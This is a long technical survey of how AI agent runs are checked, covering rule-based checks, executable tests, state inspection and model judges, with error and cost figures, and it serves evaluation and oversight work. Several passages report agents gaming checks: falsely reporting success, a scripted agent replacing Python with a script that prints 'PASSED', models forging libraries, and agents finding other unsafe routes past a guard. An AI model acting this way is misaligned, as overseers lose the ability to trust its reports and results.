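# Choosing checks for AI agent runs under token and latency budgets: deterministic checks, executable tests, state inspection and semantic judges

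## What can be checked in an agent run, and how a check is measured

An AI agent is a language model that receives a task and works in a loop, calling tools such as a database query or a file editor and reading the results, until it finishes or runs out of budget. Agents make mistakes and sometimes report success anyway, so a person or a program has to check whether the work was right. Human review is slow and expensive. Automatic checks range from a one-line rule that takes almost no time or money to run to a second agent that spends a minute or more looking for evidence. With a limited budget of time and tokens (the units of text by which providers bill model use), nobody can run every check on everything.

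Suppose an online shop's agent must refund an order, update the spreadsheet that tracks refunds, and email the customer. The *run*, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of what the agent did and what it got back. In this run, the agent looked up the order, read the refund policy, called the payment tool, wrote a formula into the spreadsheet and sent the email. The *trace* is the stored record of the run, including the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and perhaps screenshots. The *state* is what the shop's systems contain afterwards, which here includes a row in the order table, a changed spreadsheet file and a message in the outbox.

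An agent's trace may not match the state it leaves behind. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends its transcript by saying the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, however, counts the final state of the code repository as part of the trajectory. It helps to separate trace from state, because reading a trace takes only a stored file, whereas reading the state takes access to a system that is still as the agent left it.

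### Four kinds of check

A *deterministic check* applies a fixed rule to an action, a message or a trace, without calling a model or running anything the agent made. For the refund call, the rule might require a well-formed order number and an amount below the shop's limit. The same input always gets the same verdict. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, a pilot study of agents with built-in checks, point out that a repeatable rule can still be wrong, because it passes any error it doesn't cover. For example, this rule would pass a $60 refund on the wrong order, because the order number is well formed and the amount is below the limit.

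An *executable test* runs what the agent produced and compares its behaviour with the intended behaviour. The shop could feed the new spreadsheet formula three refunds with a known total, then an empty row, and check the results. The test can find faults that are hard to see by reading the formula, but only for inputs its writer thought of.

*State inspection* reads the environment after the agent has acted. For example, a query on the order table can confirm that an order has exactly one refund, for the right amount. This catches a payment call that timed out without moving any money, even if the agent reports success.

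Checking whether the email is polite and accurate requires a *semantic judge*, because no formula can measure politeness. A semantic judge is a language model (or a vision-language model, where screenshots matter) that decides whether the work meets a requirement. To check accuracy, the judge needs more than the email, which may misstate what the shop refunded. A judge that can query the trace or the database before it decides is an *evidence-gathering judge*.

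Different kinds of check often catch different faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and planted faults in correct runs. In one fault, the agent refunds an order without first checking that it is eligible. For full-price orders, the refund amount is still correct and the reply to the customer is word for word the same, so checking the refund or the reply does not reveal the fault. A rule on the sequence of tool calls caught all 50 runs with this fault. The same set of rules missed all 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise, because none of the rules covered the reply.

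In practice, people combine different kinds of check. The sample refund task that Anthropic describes has rules on the tool calls (verify identity, refund at most $100, send a confirmation), a ten-turn limit, a state check that the refund was processed, and a model-graded check of whether the agent showed empathy. The verifier in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of agents in changing environments, combines checks within a single action, comparing identifiers exactly and using a model to judge free text. It agreed with the reference labels on 98% of 450 runs, better than judges that relied on a model alone.

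### Counting a check's errors

A check can pass wrong work (a *false accept*) or fail right work (a *false reject*). Suppose the shop's agent handles 200 refunds, and careful reviewers establish that 160 were right and 40 were wrong. A check then returns the following verdicts.

| | Check passes | Check fails | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right runs | 136 | 16 | 8 | 160 |
| Wrong runs | 8 | 28 | 4 | 40 |

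The false accept rate is 8 out of 40 wrong runs, or 20%. The false reject rate is 16 out of 160 right runs, or 10%. *Coverage*, the share of cases on which the check gives any verdict, is 188 out of 200, or 94%.

Most papers report precision and recall instead, and both depend on which outcome the writer calls "positive". *Precision* is the share of runs labelled positive that really are positive. *Recall* is the share of truly positive runs that the check labels positive. If success is positive, the check above has a precision of 136/144, or 94%, and a recall of 136/160, or 85%. If failure is positive, the same check on the same runs has a precision of 28/44, or 64%, and a recall of 28/40, or 70%. The meaning of "false positive" changes too. It is a wrong run that the check accepted (20%) if success is positive, and a right run that the check rejected (10%) if failure is positive.

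Papers differ on whether success or failure counts as positive, often without comment. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a verifier for agents that operate computers through the screen, counts success as positive, while Mohammadi counts failure. To avoid this ambiguity, this report gives results as false accepts and false rejects wherever the published numbers allow it. In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote executable checks for agent tasks. With success as positive, the top-ranked model, GPT-6-astra, had a true positive rate of 67.4% and a true negative rate of 94.6%. Its checks therefore failed to accept 32.6% of valid solutions and passed at most 5.4% of invalid ones. The second figure is an upper limit because a check that crashed got no credit on either side. In Mohammadi's study, a judge that saw only the request and the final reply had a recall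 of 61% and a false alarm rate of 33%, with failure as positive, which means 39% false accepts and 33% false rejects.

A check's recall means little without its false-positive rate, and vice versa. The smallest of the five judge models in Mohammadi's study had the best recall, flagging 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs.

Another weakness of precision is that it changes with the share of failing runs, even when the check stays the same (Bayes' rule gives the exact relation). *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports failure detectors with a precision of 0.97 to 0.99 on a collection in which 87% of the runs had failed. One of them caught 63% of failures with a false alarm rate of 10%. Its precision would drop to 0.25 if only 5% of runs failed, and to 0.06 if 1% did. Small samples also make precision uncertain. Mohammadi's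 best judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate extends to 3.6%. If 5% of traffic were faulty, its precision could be anywhere between 0.55 and 1.

Runs without a verdict force a choice as well. Sun and colleagues let their verifier abstain and then count each abstention as a "fail". On AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, it decided 82% of runs and got 95.1% of those right; with abstentions counted as fails, accuracy over all runs was 90.5%. In the table above the same convention would lift the false reject rate from 10% to 15%. Coverage can also run out silently. The rule on refund amounts returns "pass" for a run with a rude email, since it never looks at the email. By requirement this is a gap in coverage, and by run it is a false accept. (The word has yet another sense in Afoud and Wu, who use it for the share of runs in which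 the agent gave an answer at all.)

### What a check costs

A cap on refunds takes minutes to write, but some checks take weeks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for web tasks that took an expert three weeks and 32 experiments, and came to about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. An AI agent that started from blank prompts reached about 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time. If a check costs *W* to write and *u* to use each time, its cost per run over *n* runs is *W*/*n* + *u*. The shop issues refunds all day, so even a large *W* adds little to each run. For a task that comes up once, a general-purpose judge with a small *W* and a larger *u* will often be cheaper.

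When a check uses a model, tokens make up much of *u*. On AndroidWorld, Sun and colleagues measured 39,200 tokens and 97 seconds per run for their evidence-gathering verifier, against 16,200 tokens and 60 seconds for a single model-written script. The verifier used more tokens on recorded runs, between 345,000 and 378,000 per run on one collection, where three simpler judges together used about 35,000. About half of the verifier's time on AndroidWorld was spent writing checks for the task, which can be reused if the same task recurs.

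The cost of a check is only loosely related to the number of tokens it uses. A small model that reads a long trace may cost less than a large one that reads a short summary, and machine time adds to the cost. Afoud and Wu put the running cost of a deterministic check at zero and count compilers and test runners as deterministic checks. This is fair for model calls, but a test suite that occupies a machine for ten minutes still costs money.

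The environment a check needs is easy to overlook. Tests need a sandbox, an isolated machine where faulty code can do no harm. State inspection needs access to the state, either live or saved in a snapshot. Sun and colleagues save the emulated phone after each run and need about fifteen seconds to restore it, and their verifier has full administrator access to the device. A shop's order table changes by the minute, so a check run an hour late may find a refund that a clerk issued rather than the agent.

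### What the verdict is for

How much checking is practical depends on how the verdict will be used. When a team grades finished runs to measure an agent or pick training examples, nobody is waiting for the result, so the check can take minutes to read the whole trace and the final state. Sun and colleagues recommend their verifier for this kind of work and advise against interactive use. False accepts are particularly harmful in training because a wrong run becomes an example to imitate.

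To select among candidates, such as five drafts of an email, a check only needs to rank them by score, so a judge that is too strict by the same amount on every draft still picks the right one. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) sets the problem up this way, with a model that scores a single action or a whole trajectory. But compute grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Candidates that change the state, such as refunds issued by a shop, also each need their own copy of the environment, because the shop cannot issue them all for real and then choose one.

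To stop a bad action, the check has to judge the payment call before the money moves, with only the first part of the trace available, while the agent and perhaps the customer wait. It can read the current order table, but not the effects of a payment that has not happened yet. A false reject at this stage blocks useful work. Even accurate blocking may achieve little by itself. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of customer-service agents in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from one study and needs replication, according to the survey.

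Results from one of these uses do not carry over to another. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for auditing agents before, during and after a run. Before the refund, only the agent's configuration exists, and an auditor can ask whether the agent holds a permission it does not need, such as deleting orders. During the run, the auditor has a growing part of the trace and can ask whether the agent is heading for failure. Afterwards, the auditor has the complete trace and can ask which step went wrong. *CatchBench* uses separate labels and a separate metric for each question and does not combine the results into one ranking.

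### Where the reference verdict comes from

Every error rate above is measured against a *reference verdict* on whether each run was right. These verdicts usually come from human labels, tests hidden from the system being evaluated, or the evaluator that ships with a benchmark, and all three sources contain mistakes.

Human annotators sometimes disagree about whether a run succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) reports 89.3% agreement on one set of web runs. When Rosset and colleagues showed annotators their automatic judge's reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly all from success to failure. The judge's reasoning included failures they had missed, though some of the changes may have been deference. The same team reviewed 30 runs that the *AgentRewardBench* annotators had labelled successful and considered 8 of them failures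 under its own guidelines. It reports this as a false positive rate of about 0.27, but the figure is one minus precision, because it is a share of the runs labelled successful, not of the runs that failed.

Grading programs have bugs. Yin and colleagues audited the evaluators behind 267 benchmark tasks and dropped 45 of them, including all 37 from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In 35 of those 37, the evaluator counted skipped tests as passes. Evaluators can also reject correct answers, and these errors can be just as large. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after repairs to the grading and a less restrictive setup for the agent.

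Faulty reference labels distort the measured quality of a check. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, Sun and colleagues counted 28 false accepts by a verifier among about 201 runs that the official evaluator had failed, a rate of 13.9%. Closer examination showed that the evaluator was wrong in about 18 of the 28, and excluding those runs lowers the rate to about 5.5%. The corrected rate is probably too low, because the correction covers only cases where the verifier and evaluator disagreed, so a wrong run that both passed is not counted.

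Mohammadi avoids the problem by using a scripted agent to produce runs that are correct by design. A program then inserts one known fault into a copy of a run, which gives an exact label without annotation. The drawback is that the mix of planted faults is unlike the mistakes a real agent makes.

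## Deterministic checks on actions, messages and traces

Deterministic checks differ in how much of the trace they read. Some examine the structure of a single tool call, while others examine the sequence of calls so far or the agent's final answer.

### Rules on tool calls

A format or schema check tests whether a single call is well formed. For a refund, the call must parse as JSON (a text format that agents commonly use for tool calls) and contain an order number and an amount, but it can pass even if both values are wrong.

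A check against a list of allowed or forbidden calls uses only the tool's name. For example, the shop's agent may look up orders and issue refunds, but any call to the tool that deletes orders fails the check, whatever its arguments.

Rules about the order or number of calls need the trace up to the current call. They can require a lookup before each refund, or allow only one refund per order. A rule of this kind caught all 50 skipped eligibility checks in Mohammadi's refund desk. A cap on repeated calls also counts calls, but Afoud and Wu class it as a "guard" because it stops a looping agent but doesn't evaluate whether anything the agent did was correct.

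Limits on arguments compare the values in a call with a fixed number, or with a fact from earlier in the trace. Suppose the shop's policy reads: "Look up an order before refunding it. Refund no more than the customer paid, and only within 30 days of delivery." As code, this becomes:

```
when get_order(id) returns a record:
    known[id] = record        # paid, refunded, delivered_on

before issue_refund(id, amount):
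    if id not in known:
        block "look up the order first"
    order = known[id]
    if amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
        block "more than the customer paid"
    if order.delivered_on is missing
       or today - order.delivered_on > 30 days:
        block "outside the 30-day window"
    allow
```

How the rule handles a missing delivery date determines whether it wrongly blocks refunds or wrongly allows them. An order that the customer collected in person has no delivery date, so this rule blocks a legitimate refund. If the programmer leaves out the test for a missing date, and the comparison with an empty date evaluates to false, the rule allows refunds on collected orders with no time limit.

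The rule also has a bug. After a refund, the stored record still holds the old amount, so a second refund on the same order will also pass on every run. Deleting the record after each refund would fix this, because the agent would have to look the order up again.

How much such gaps matter depends on what the rule leaves unread. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, planted typical programming mistakes in three checkers and then generated wrong outputs to run through them. The buggy checkers accepted 83.2% of wrong maths answers, 86.9% of wrong tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs. Stricter versions accepted none. For tool calls, Ray also added the missing tests one at a time:

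| Tests in the checker | Wrong tool calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 87% |
| + correct tool name | 75% |
| + correct argument values | 37% |
| + no unexpected fields | 25% |
| + no duplicate fields | 12% |
| + nothing in the output except one JSON object | 0% |

The test on argument values catches the most faults here. These percentages reflect the faults that Ray chose to generate, and a real agent would make a different mix of mistakes. The strict checkers' zeros are limited in the same way, because Ray wrote those checkers with the same list of faults in view. A search can easily find a checker's holes, and that result does carry over to real agents. In 94 of 100 trials, a random search through a fixed pool of answer templates, given only the buggy maths checker's verdicts, needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer that passed. A team that trains an agent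 against such a checker should expect the agent to find the holes too.

### Comparing an answer with a reference

When a run ends in a name, a number or a list, a rule can compare that answer with a stored reference. Exact comparison rejects a lot of correct work. Lù and colleagues examined a web task with the question "What's the closest national park to the largest city in Maine?" An agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park. The grader marked this as a failure because its rule accepted only the string "Acadia National Park". Across the web benchmarks in their collection, the official rule-based graders rejected 44.1% of the runs that experts called successful.

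Much of this is avoidable. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark that presents the same websites in designs from different eras, normalises both answers before comparing them, removing differences in accents, capital letters, spacing, quotation marks and Markdown formatting. It can then require an exact match, require or exclude a phrase, compare numbers, or compare lists with or without regard to order. The number matcher parses "57.7 million" and "thirteen" as numbers, and the phrase matcher only matches whole words, so "10" does not match inside "100". The sentence above would have passed a rule that only requires the phrase "Acadia National Park".

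These rules agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on all but one of 768 recorded runs (99.87%). However, the judge had passed 757 of those runs, so a rule that accepted everything would have scored 98.6%. The comparison is good evidence that normalisation fixes false rejects, but it provides very little evidence about false accepts. Ishmam and Marino's tests of each rule provide better evidence on those, because every rule had to reject three plausible wrong answers to its own task, as well as the correct answers to other tasks.

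Looser matching can accept wrong answers. Ray ran 100 maths outputs through two checkers built on open-source software. The more permissive one, math-verify, accepted 10 of the 60 outputs that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the right value appeared somewhere in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether they are wrong depends partly on the definition. The stricter checker accepted none of them, but it could parse only 76 of the 100 outputs, while math-verify could parse 90. Neither checker rejected any of the 40 correct answers.

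In the same exercise, a JSON validator rejected all 80 wrong tool calls because it could not parse any of them. It would also have rejected correct calls in the same format. A false accept rate should therefore be reported with coverage, because a check can have a rate of zero without parsing a single call.

### Errors that a rule does not express

A bug like the double refund can be fixed. But even with a tighter limit on the amount, the rule cannot detect other errors, such as a refund on the wrong order, because it has no access to what the customer wanted.

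Afoud and Wu build their agent around this division. A *gate* is a deterministic check in program logic, and a *judge* is a model that answers one question no gate can settle. Their clearest example of the limit of gates is a research question with four linked steps, whose answer is the explorer Sebastian Cabot. The agent had to find a man's birthplace, then the Italian navigator who explored the east coast of the birthplace's continent for England, then the navigator's son. It correctly identified the birthplace as Guadalajara. But its plan then called for a navigator connected with the region's name, which led it to the wrong man. The agent used this result in the next step and arrived at James Cook.

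Every intermediate answer passed every gate: it was non-empty, had the right type and appeared in a paragraph that the agent had retrieved. Only the combination of answers was wrong. Afoud and Wu propose another gate that would have caught the error, because the second step returned a person and the third step needed a region. But that gate would still pass a chain with the wrong person if the types fit.

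Gates nevertheless accounted for most of the rejections and corrections in Afoud and Wu's pilot, which had 47 runs on five questions with a small model. They rejected 24 outputs, and in 8 cases the agent then gave a different answer that passed. The judges rejected 3 outputs, with 1 such correction. A correction here means only that the checks accepted the new answer. The judge caught an agent that had submitted a placeholder, "[...]", as its answer. All seven answer gates had let it through, and a new three-line gate now stops it. Afoud and Wu recommend making this routine by running a judge during development and turning whatever it catches repeatedly into a gate.

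### From a written policy to a rule

Companies write their policies in prose, so someone has to translate them into enforceable rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates most of this translation. It compiles a policy document into rules that intercept each of the agent's tool calls and determine whether it runs.

A rule in this format has an identifier, a type, a list of tools, a predicate and the policy sentence it came from. The predicate is a named condition that code can evaluate, such as "the cabin is basic economy". The type is either *forbidden*, which blocks the call while the predicate is true, or *precondition*, which blocks the call until the predicate is true. If a fact is missing, as with the missing delivery date, a precondition blocks the call and a forbidden rule lets it through. The compiler therefore uses preconditions where possible for anything that needs confirmation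 or authorisation. Facts come only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent can't unlock a call by writing "the customer has agreed".

Compilation has four steps:

1. Code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition from a fixed vocabulary and to the tools it concerns. It does this five times, and a later majority vote drops unstable results.
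3. Code compares each candidate rule with the tools' published parameters, and repairs or rejects rules that cannot work.
4. Code writes out the surviving rules, with a record of every repair and rejection.

For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a forbidden rule on the tool that changes the flights in a reservation.

The third step is essential. Yu and colleagues compiled the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, and found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for airline and 13% of those for retail. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past the start. In a test without any of these repairs, 8 of 14 airline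 rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

A rule can also run without errors but implement the policy incorrectly. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule instead blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time they should be sent. The rule passed all the structural tests, but Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rules over old runs of an agent that had no rules. In the successful runs, this rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Anyone with stored traces can run the same check before deploying a rule, without any model calls.

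With the rules in place, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline domain and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail, as measured by a separate set of hand-written rules. The airline agent made a third as many state-changing calls but completed more tasks, 47.6% against 39.2%. That difference is not significant for a single attempt, but it is for succeeding at the same task two, three or four times in a row. Retail task success hardly changed.

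These percentages are shares of the calls that went through, not false accept rates. Of the 40 bad calls that the retail rules let through, 21 fell under two policy clauses that the compiler had not turned into rules. One of those clauses governs where a refund may go. The airline policy lets basic economy passengers change cabin if their flights stay the same, but the rule above also blocks those changes, and Yu and colleagues confirmed four such refusals. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two rule sets could not have revealed it.

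### The same job done by a model

As an alternative to compiled rules, Yu and colleagues also built a check in which a language model reads the whole dialogue before every state-changing call. Over 250 simulated airline conversations, this check needed 347 model calls and lengthened the average conversation from 21.3 to 37.1 seconds. The compiled rules took about 3 microseconds per decision.

Task success did not differ significantly between the rules and the model. Single-attempt success was 47.6% with the rules and 47.2% with the model, while the share of tasks solved in all five attempts was 32.0% with the rules and 38.0% with the model. The confidence interval for the difference in that share runs from 6 points in favour of the rules to 18 points in favour of the model, so a real advantage for the model remains possible. When a weaker, locally hosted model did the verifying, the share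 fell to 16.0%, significantly below the rules.

*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares code with a model for checking an agent's decisions against the same requirements. In its synthetic office tasks, a model first extracts the requirements from a request and writes them as a list of conditions on whole-number settings. Code and a second model then separately check the agent's decision against this list. Of 61 decisions that violated the request, code flagged 78.7% and the second model 59.0%. On 28 acceptable decisions, code's false reject rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the second model's.

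The violations that code missed seem to come from the first step, extracting the requirements, because no violating decision got through when the researchers supplied the correct ones. Code is also bound to beat a model at arithmetic on a few settings, and the model here, Qwen3-8B, is small. A second model showed no difference from code, but that comparison included only four violating decisions.

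In *FORMALJUDGE*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) have a model write the conditions for each task. Suppose a user wants a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booking starting on the day the flight arrives. The system first collects facts from the trace, parsing structured fields where it can and using a model where it cannot. It finds that the total cost is $750, the flight arrives on 16 March and the hotel booking starts on 15 March. The model writes the user's requirements in Dafny, a language for programs with provable properties, and an automatic prover called Z3 tests whether the facts satisfy them. The run fails because the hotel booking starts a day before the flight arrives, although the cost is within budget.

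The proof covers only the last step, from facts to verdict. If the model misreads the arrival date or overlooks a requirement, the prover will produce a valid proof of the wrong claim. The check as a whole is therefore not deterministic, even though the prover is. With NOMOS, by contrast, a person can read the finished rules before they are applied to any case.

Zhou and colleagues report that FormalJudge improves accuracy by an average of 16.6% over a plain model judge. However, their reference labels are a majority vote of three frontier models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, which is also the judge in their main experiment. The plain judge was the same model, so the overlap does not obviously favour FormalJudge, but any mistake that all three models share is treated as the correct answer.

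### What rules cost

Few studies compare checks on both errors and price, but one on citation checking does. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) assembled 2,526 references, some genuine and some invented or altered, and ran different checkers on them. The table gives results on a public subset of 1,119 references, with costs estimated mostly from list prices. A DOI is a publication's permanent identifier.

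| Check | False accepts | False rejects | Model cost per 1,000 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: does the DOI exist? | 78.2% | 4.3% | $0.00 |
| Rule-based tool, several databases | 18.0% | 5.1% | $0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one call | 8.4% | 16.1% | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 3.3% | 47.8% | $5.61 |

Other models cost $0.17 to $5.00 with a single call, and model-based checkers with tools cost $3.42 to $13.25. The second row probably overstates the tool's performance, because Kim and colleagues developed that tool alongside the benchmark and treat its result as an upper bound.

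The high false reject rate in the last row comes from flagging a citation as soon as one database had no match. Kim and colleagues reproduced this behavior as a fixed rule, which rejected 73% of genuine citations. A rule that flagged a citation only when every database lacked it rejected 5%, though it missed more altered citations. Both rules use the same lookups and require the same resources to run.

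The zeros in the table don't include the work of writing the rules, which is the largest burden for many tasks. Lù and colleagues say task-specific rules take experts a long time to design. Ishmam and Marino needed rules for 231 tasks. For each task, a language model drafted a rule along with three correct and three wrong sample answers, a second model tried to break the rule, and the authors reviewed any problems this exposed. In the process, they corrected five of their own reference answers and gave up on rules for two tasks that were too subjective. The rules check the agent's answer rather than the web page, so each one could be reused across all six designs of its website.

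Policy rules spread the effort over more runs, since one rule covers every conversation in which its tool comes up. Compiling the airline policy took 40 model calls, which cost nothing on Yu and colleagues' own hardware and $1.02 with a commercial model. But people first had to define 34 predicates for three domains, write code to evaluate each one, and list which tools can satisfy it and which arguments it reads. If the shop extends its return window to 60 days, someone only has to change a number, but if it decides that gift cards are not refundable, someone may have to write a new predicate, find where the order record stores the payment method, and replay old traces to see what else the new rule would block.

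## Executable tests: running what the agent produced

The shop's refund rule is a program. The shop might ask a coding agent to fix a fault that blocks refunds on collected orders, which have no delivery date. The agent edits the code and reports that it has fixed the fault. To check this, the shop can run the new code on a few orders and compare the results with the policy.

### From a code change to a verdict

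Testing a code change, or *patch*, takes four steps:

1. Build an environment, usually a container (an isolated copy of a system) with the program's source code and the right version of every library it needs, and apply the patch there.
2. Run *regression tests*, which passed on the old code and should still pass. They show whether the patch broke something that used to work.
3. Run *reproduction tests*, which fail on the old code because of the reported fault and should pass on the new code.
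4. Read the results, and accept the patch only if every test in both groups passed.

For the refund rule, one test of each kind might look like this:

```
# regression: a late refund stays blocked
order = Order(paid=60, delivered_on=today - 31 days)
assert refund_allowed(order, 60) == False

# reproduction: a collected order can get a refund
order = Order(paid=60, delivered_on=None, collected_on=today)
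assert refund_allowed(order, 60) == True
```

Both tests would pass even if the patch removed the time limit for collected orders altogether, because neither test tries an old one.

Setting up an environment where the code can run is often the step that takes the most work. Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-World* that every code repository has its own installation procedure, that many projects won't build reliably in a container, and that storing and distributing thousands of containers is also a burden.

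The last step goes wrong surprisingly often. While repairing a widely used set of coding tasks, Dan, Da and colleagues (*SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 2026) found a results parser that dropped failures. They also found a test runner that started up to 128 parallel workers on small files and crashed without running any tests. On one task, a missing security library caused a test to be skipped, and the grading program counted the skip as a failure. The Terminal-Bench parser that Yin and colleagues examined counted skips as passes. Logging each test's name and outcome makes such errors easy to find.

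Where the tests run also matters. The original grader ran them in the sandbox the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that a scripted agent could get full marks there without editing any source code, by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED". When real models had no network access and could not download a library, some forged one outside their patch. These runs passed in the agent's sandbox but failed when the graders applied the patch to a fresh container.

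### Hidden, public and model-written tests

A benchmark's hidden tests usually come from the human developers who fixed the original bug. The agent never sees them, so it can't tailor its patch to them. They take little effort to reuse, but they exist only for tasks somebody has already solved, so they can be used to measure agents but not to check new work.

Public tests are the ones already in the repository, so nobody has to write them, and the agent can run them while it works. Most of them check old behaviour, so they are better at catching breakage than incomplete fixes. They are also weaker evidence of a correct patch if the agent revised the patch until they passed. For this reason, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 33 studies, separates the tests that guided the agent from those an evaluator kept back for the final assessment.

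A model can write tests for any task, even one that nobody has solved, but this takes another model run. These tests are wrong far more often than human-written ones. If the same model wrote the patch, it may also have misread the request in the same way both times, in which case the tests will accept the wrong behaviour.

### Audits of benchmark tests

Even human-written tests produce many wrong results. *SWE-bench Verified* consists of 500 tasks drawn from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, each screened by three experts. Its hidden tests come from the original fixes, so the developers who wrote them wanted to confirm one particular fix and had no reason to consider other fixes, right or wrong.

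Some tests are too weak to catch wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write tests for code that the existing tests never ran. They then had it write plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems that had passed the original tests. This is a share of accepted patches, not a false accept rate. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

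In one of these tasks, the web framework Django has to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, and 25 patches passed it without converting other types to text. The new test rejects these patches, but it may be too strict. The request, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't cover passwords that aren't text, so whether the patches are wrong is debatable.

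Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for tests that are too strict. In another Django task, for example, a date field crashed when a user entered a very large year. A fix for the reported bug only has to stop the crash, but the hidden test requires the exact output "0-0-0". Aggarwal and Hu had two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that some reasonable fix would fail. This method flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks classified from earlier evidence, it flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

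Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. Of these, 61% now passed, which would raise the scores of leading systems by up to 12 percentage points. Some of the loosening probably went too far, because when they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed.

The two studies correct the same leaderboard in opposite directions, by similar amounts. Neither makes the other's correction, so the true scores remain unknown.

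OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, about 82 tasks or 16% of the full benchmark. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a correct fix fails before any test runs. OpenAI also found that leading models had memorised some of the fixes. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

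OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the independent tester Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

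In October 2026, Dan and colleagues released the repaired version, for which they had changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks:

| Main defect | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grading program or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 |
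| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The first row includes many small changes, such as running only the relevant tests instead of the whole suite, so it overstates how many verdicts were wrong. Engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, about two hours each. When they rewrote an instruction in response to a flag, a second engineer had to solve the task from the new text alone.

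The best system now solves 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, failing four, and the weakest of the eleven tested solves 87.2%. On a harder subset of 51 tasks, their scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%. So in late 2026 the benchmark is still useful for comparing cheaper models, but it hardly separates the best ones.

### What tests leave out

A test needs an expected result. If a request leaves some behaviour open, such as the output of the date field, a test that allows only one answer will reject good work, but allowing any answer would make the test useless. Passing tests is also weak evidence that people can maintain the code. According to *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026), a patch can pass while adding needless complexity, duplicated logic, poor error handling or heavier resource use. Much of an agent's work, such as the shop's email to its customer, can't be executed at all.

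A user interface can be tested by running it, but this is awkward to do with a fixed script. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), an agent follows written test steps in a browser on 200 real web applications, each with a known fault. The test for the fault passed on 99.8% of the developers' repaired versions and on 0.2% of the faulty ones, at an average cost of $0.16. These rates cover only one known repair per application, so they don't show how often the agent would reject a different repair that also works.

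### Choosing between candidate patches

When an agent makes several attempts at a task, a test helps choose among them only if some pass and others fail. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a coding agent that produced 26 patches for each SWE-bench Verified task. A single attempt solved 34.4% of the tasks. At least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4% of the tasks, so no method of choosing among them could solve more than that.

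Jain and colleagues trained two models to choose between candidate patches. One, a testing agent, explores the repository and writes a script of ten tests. A patch scores one point for each test it passes, or zero if another candidate passes more of the existing regression tests. The other model reads the task, the agent's trace and the patch without running any code, and predicts whether the run succeeded, "yes" or "no". The patch's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of both answers.

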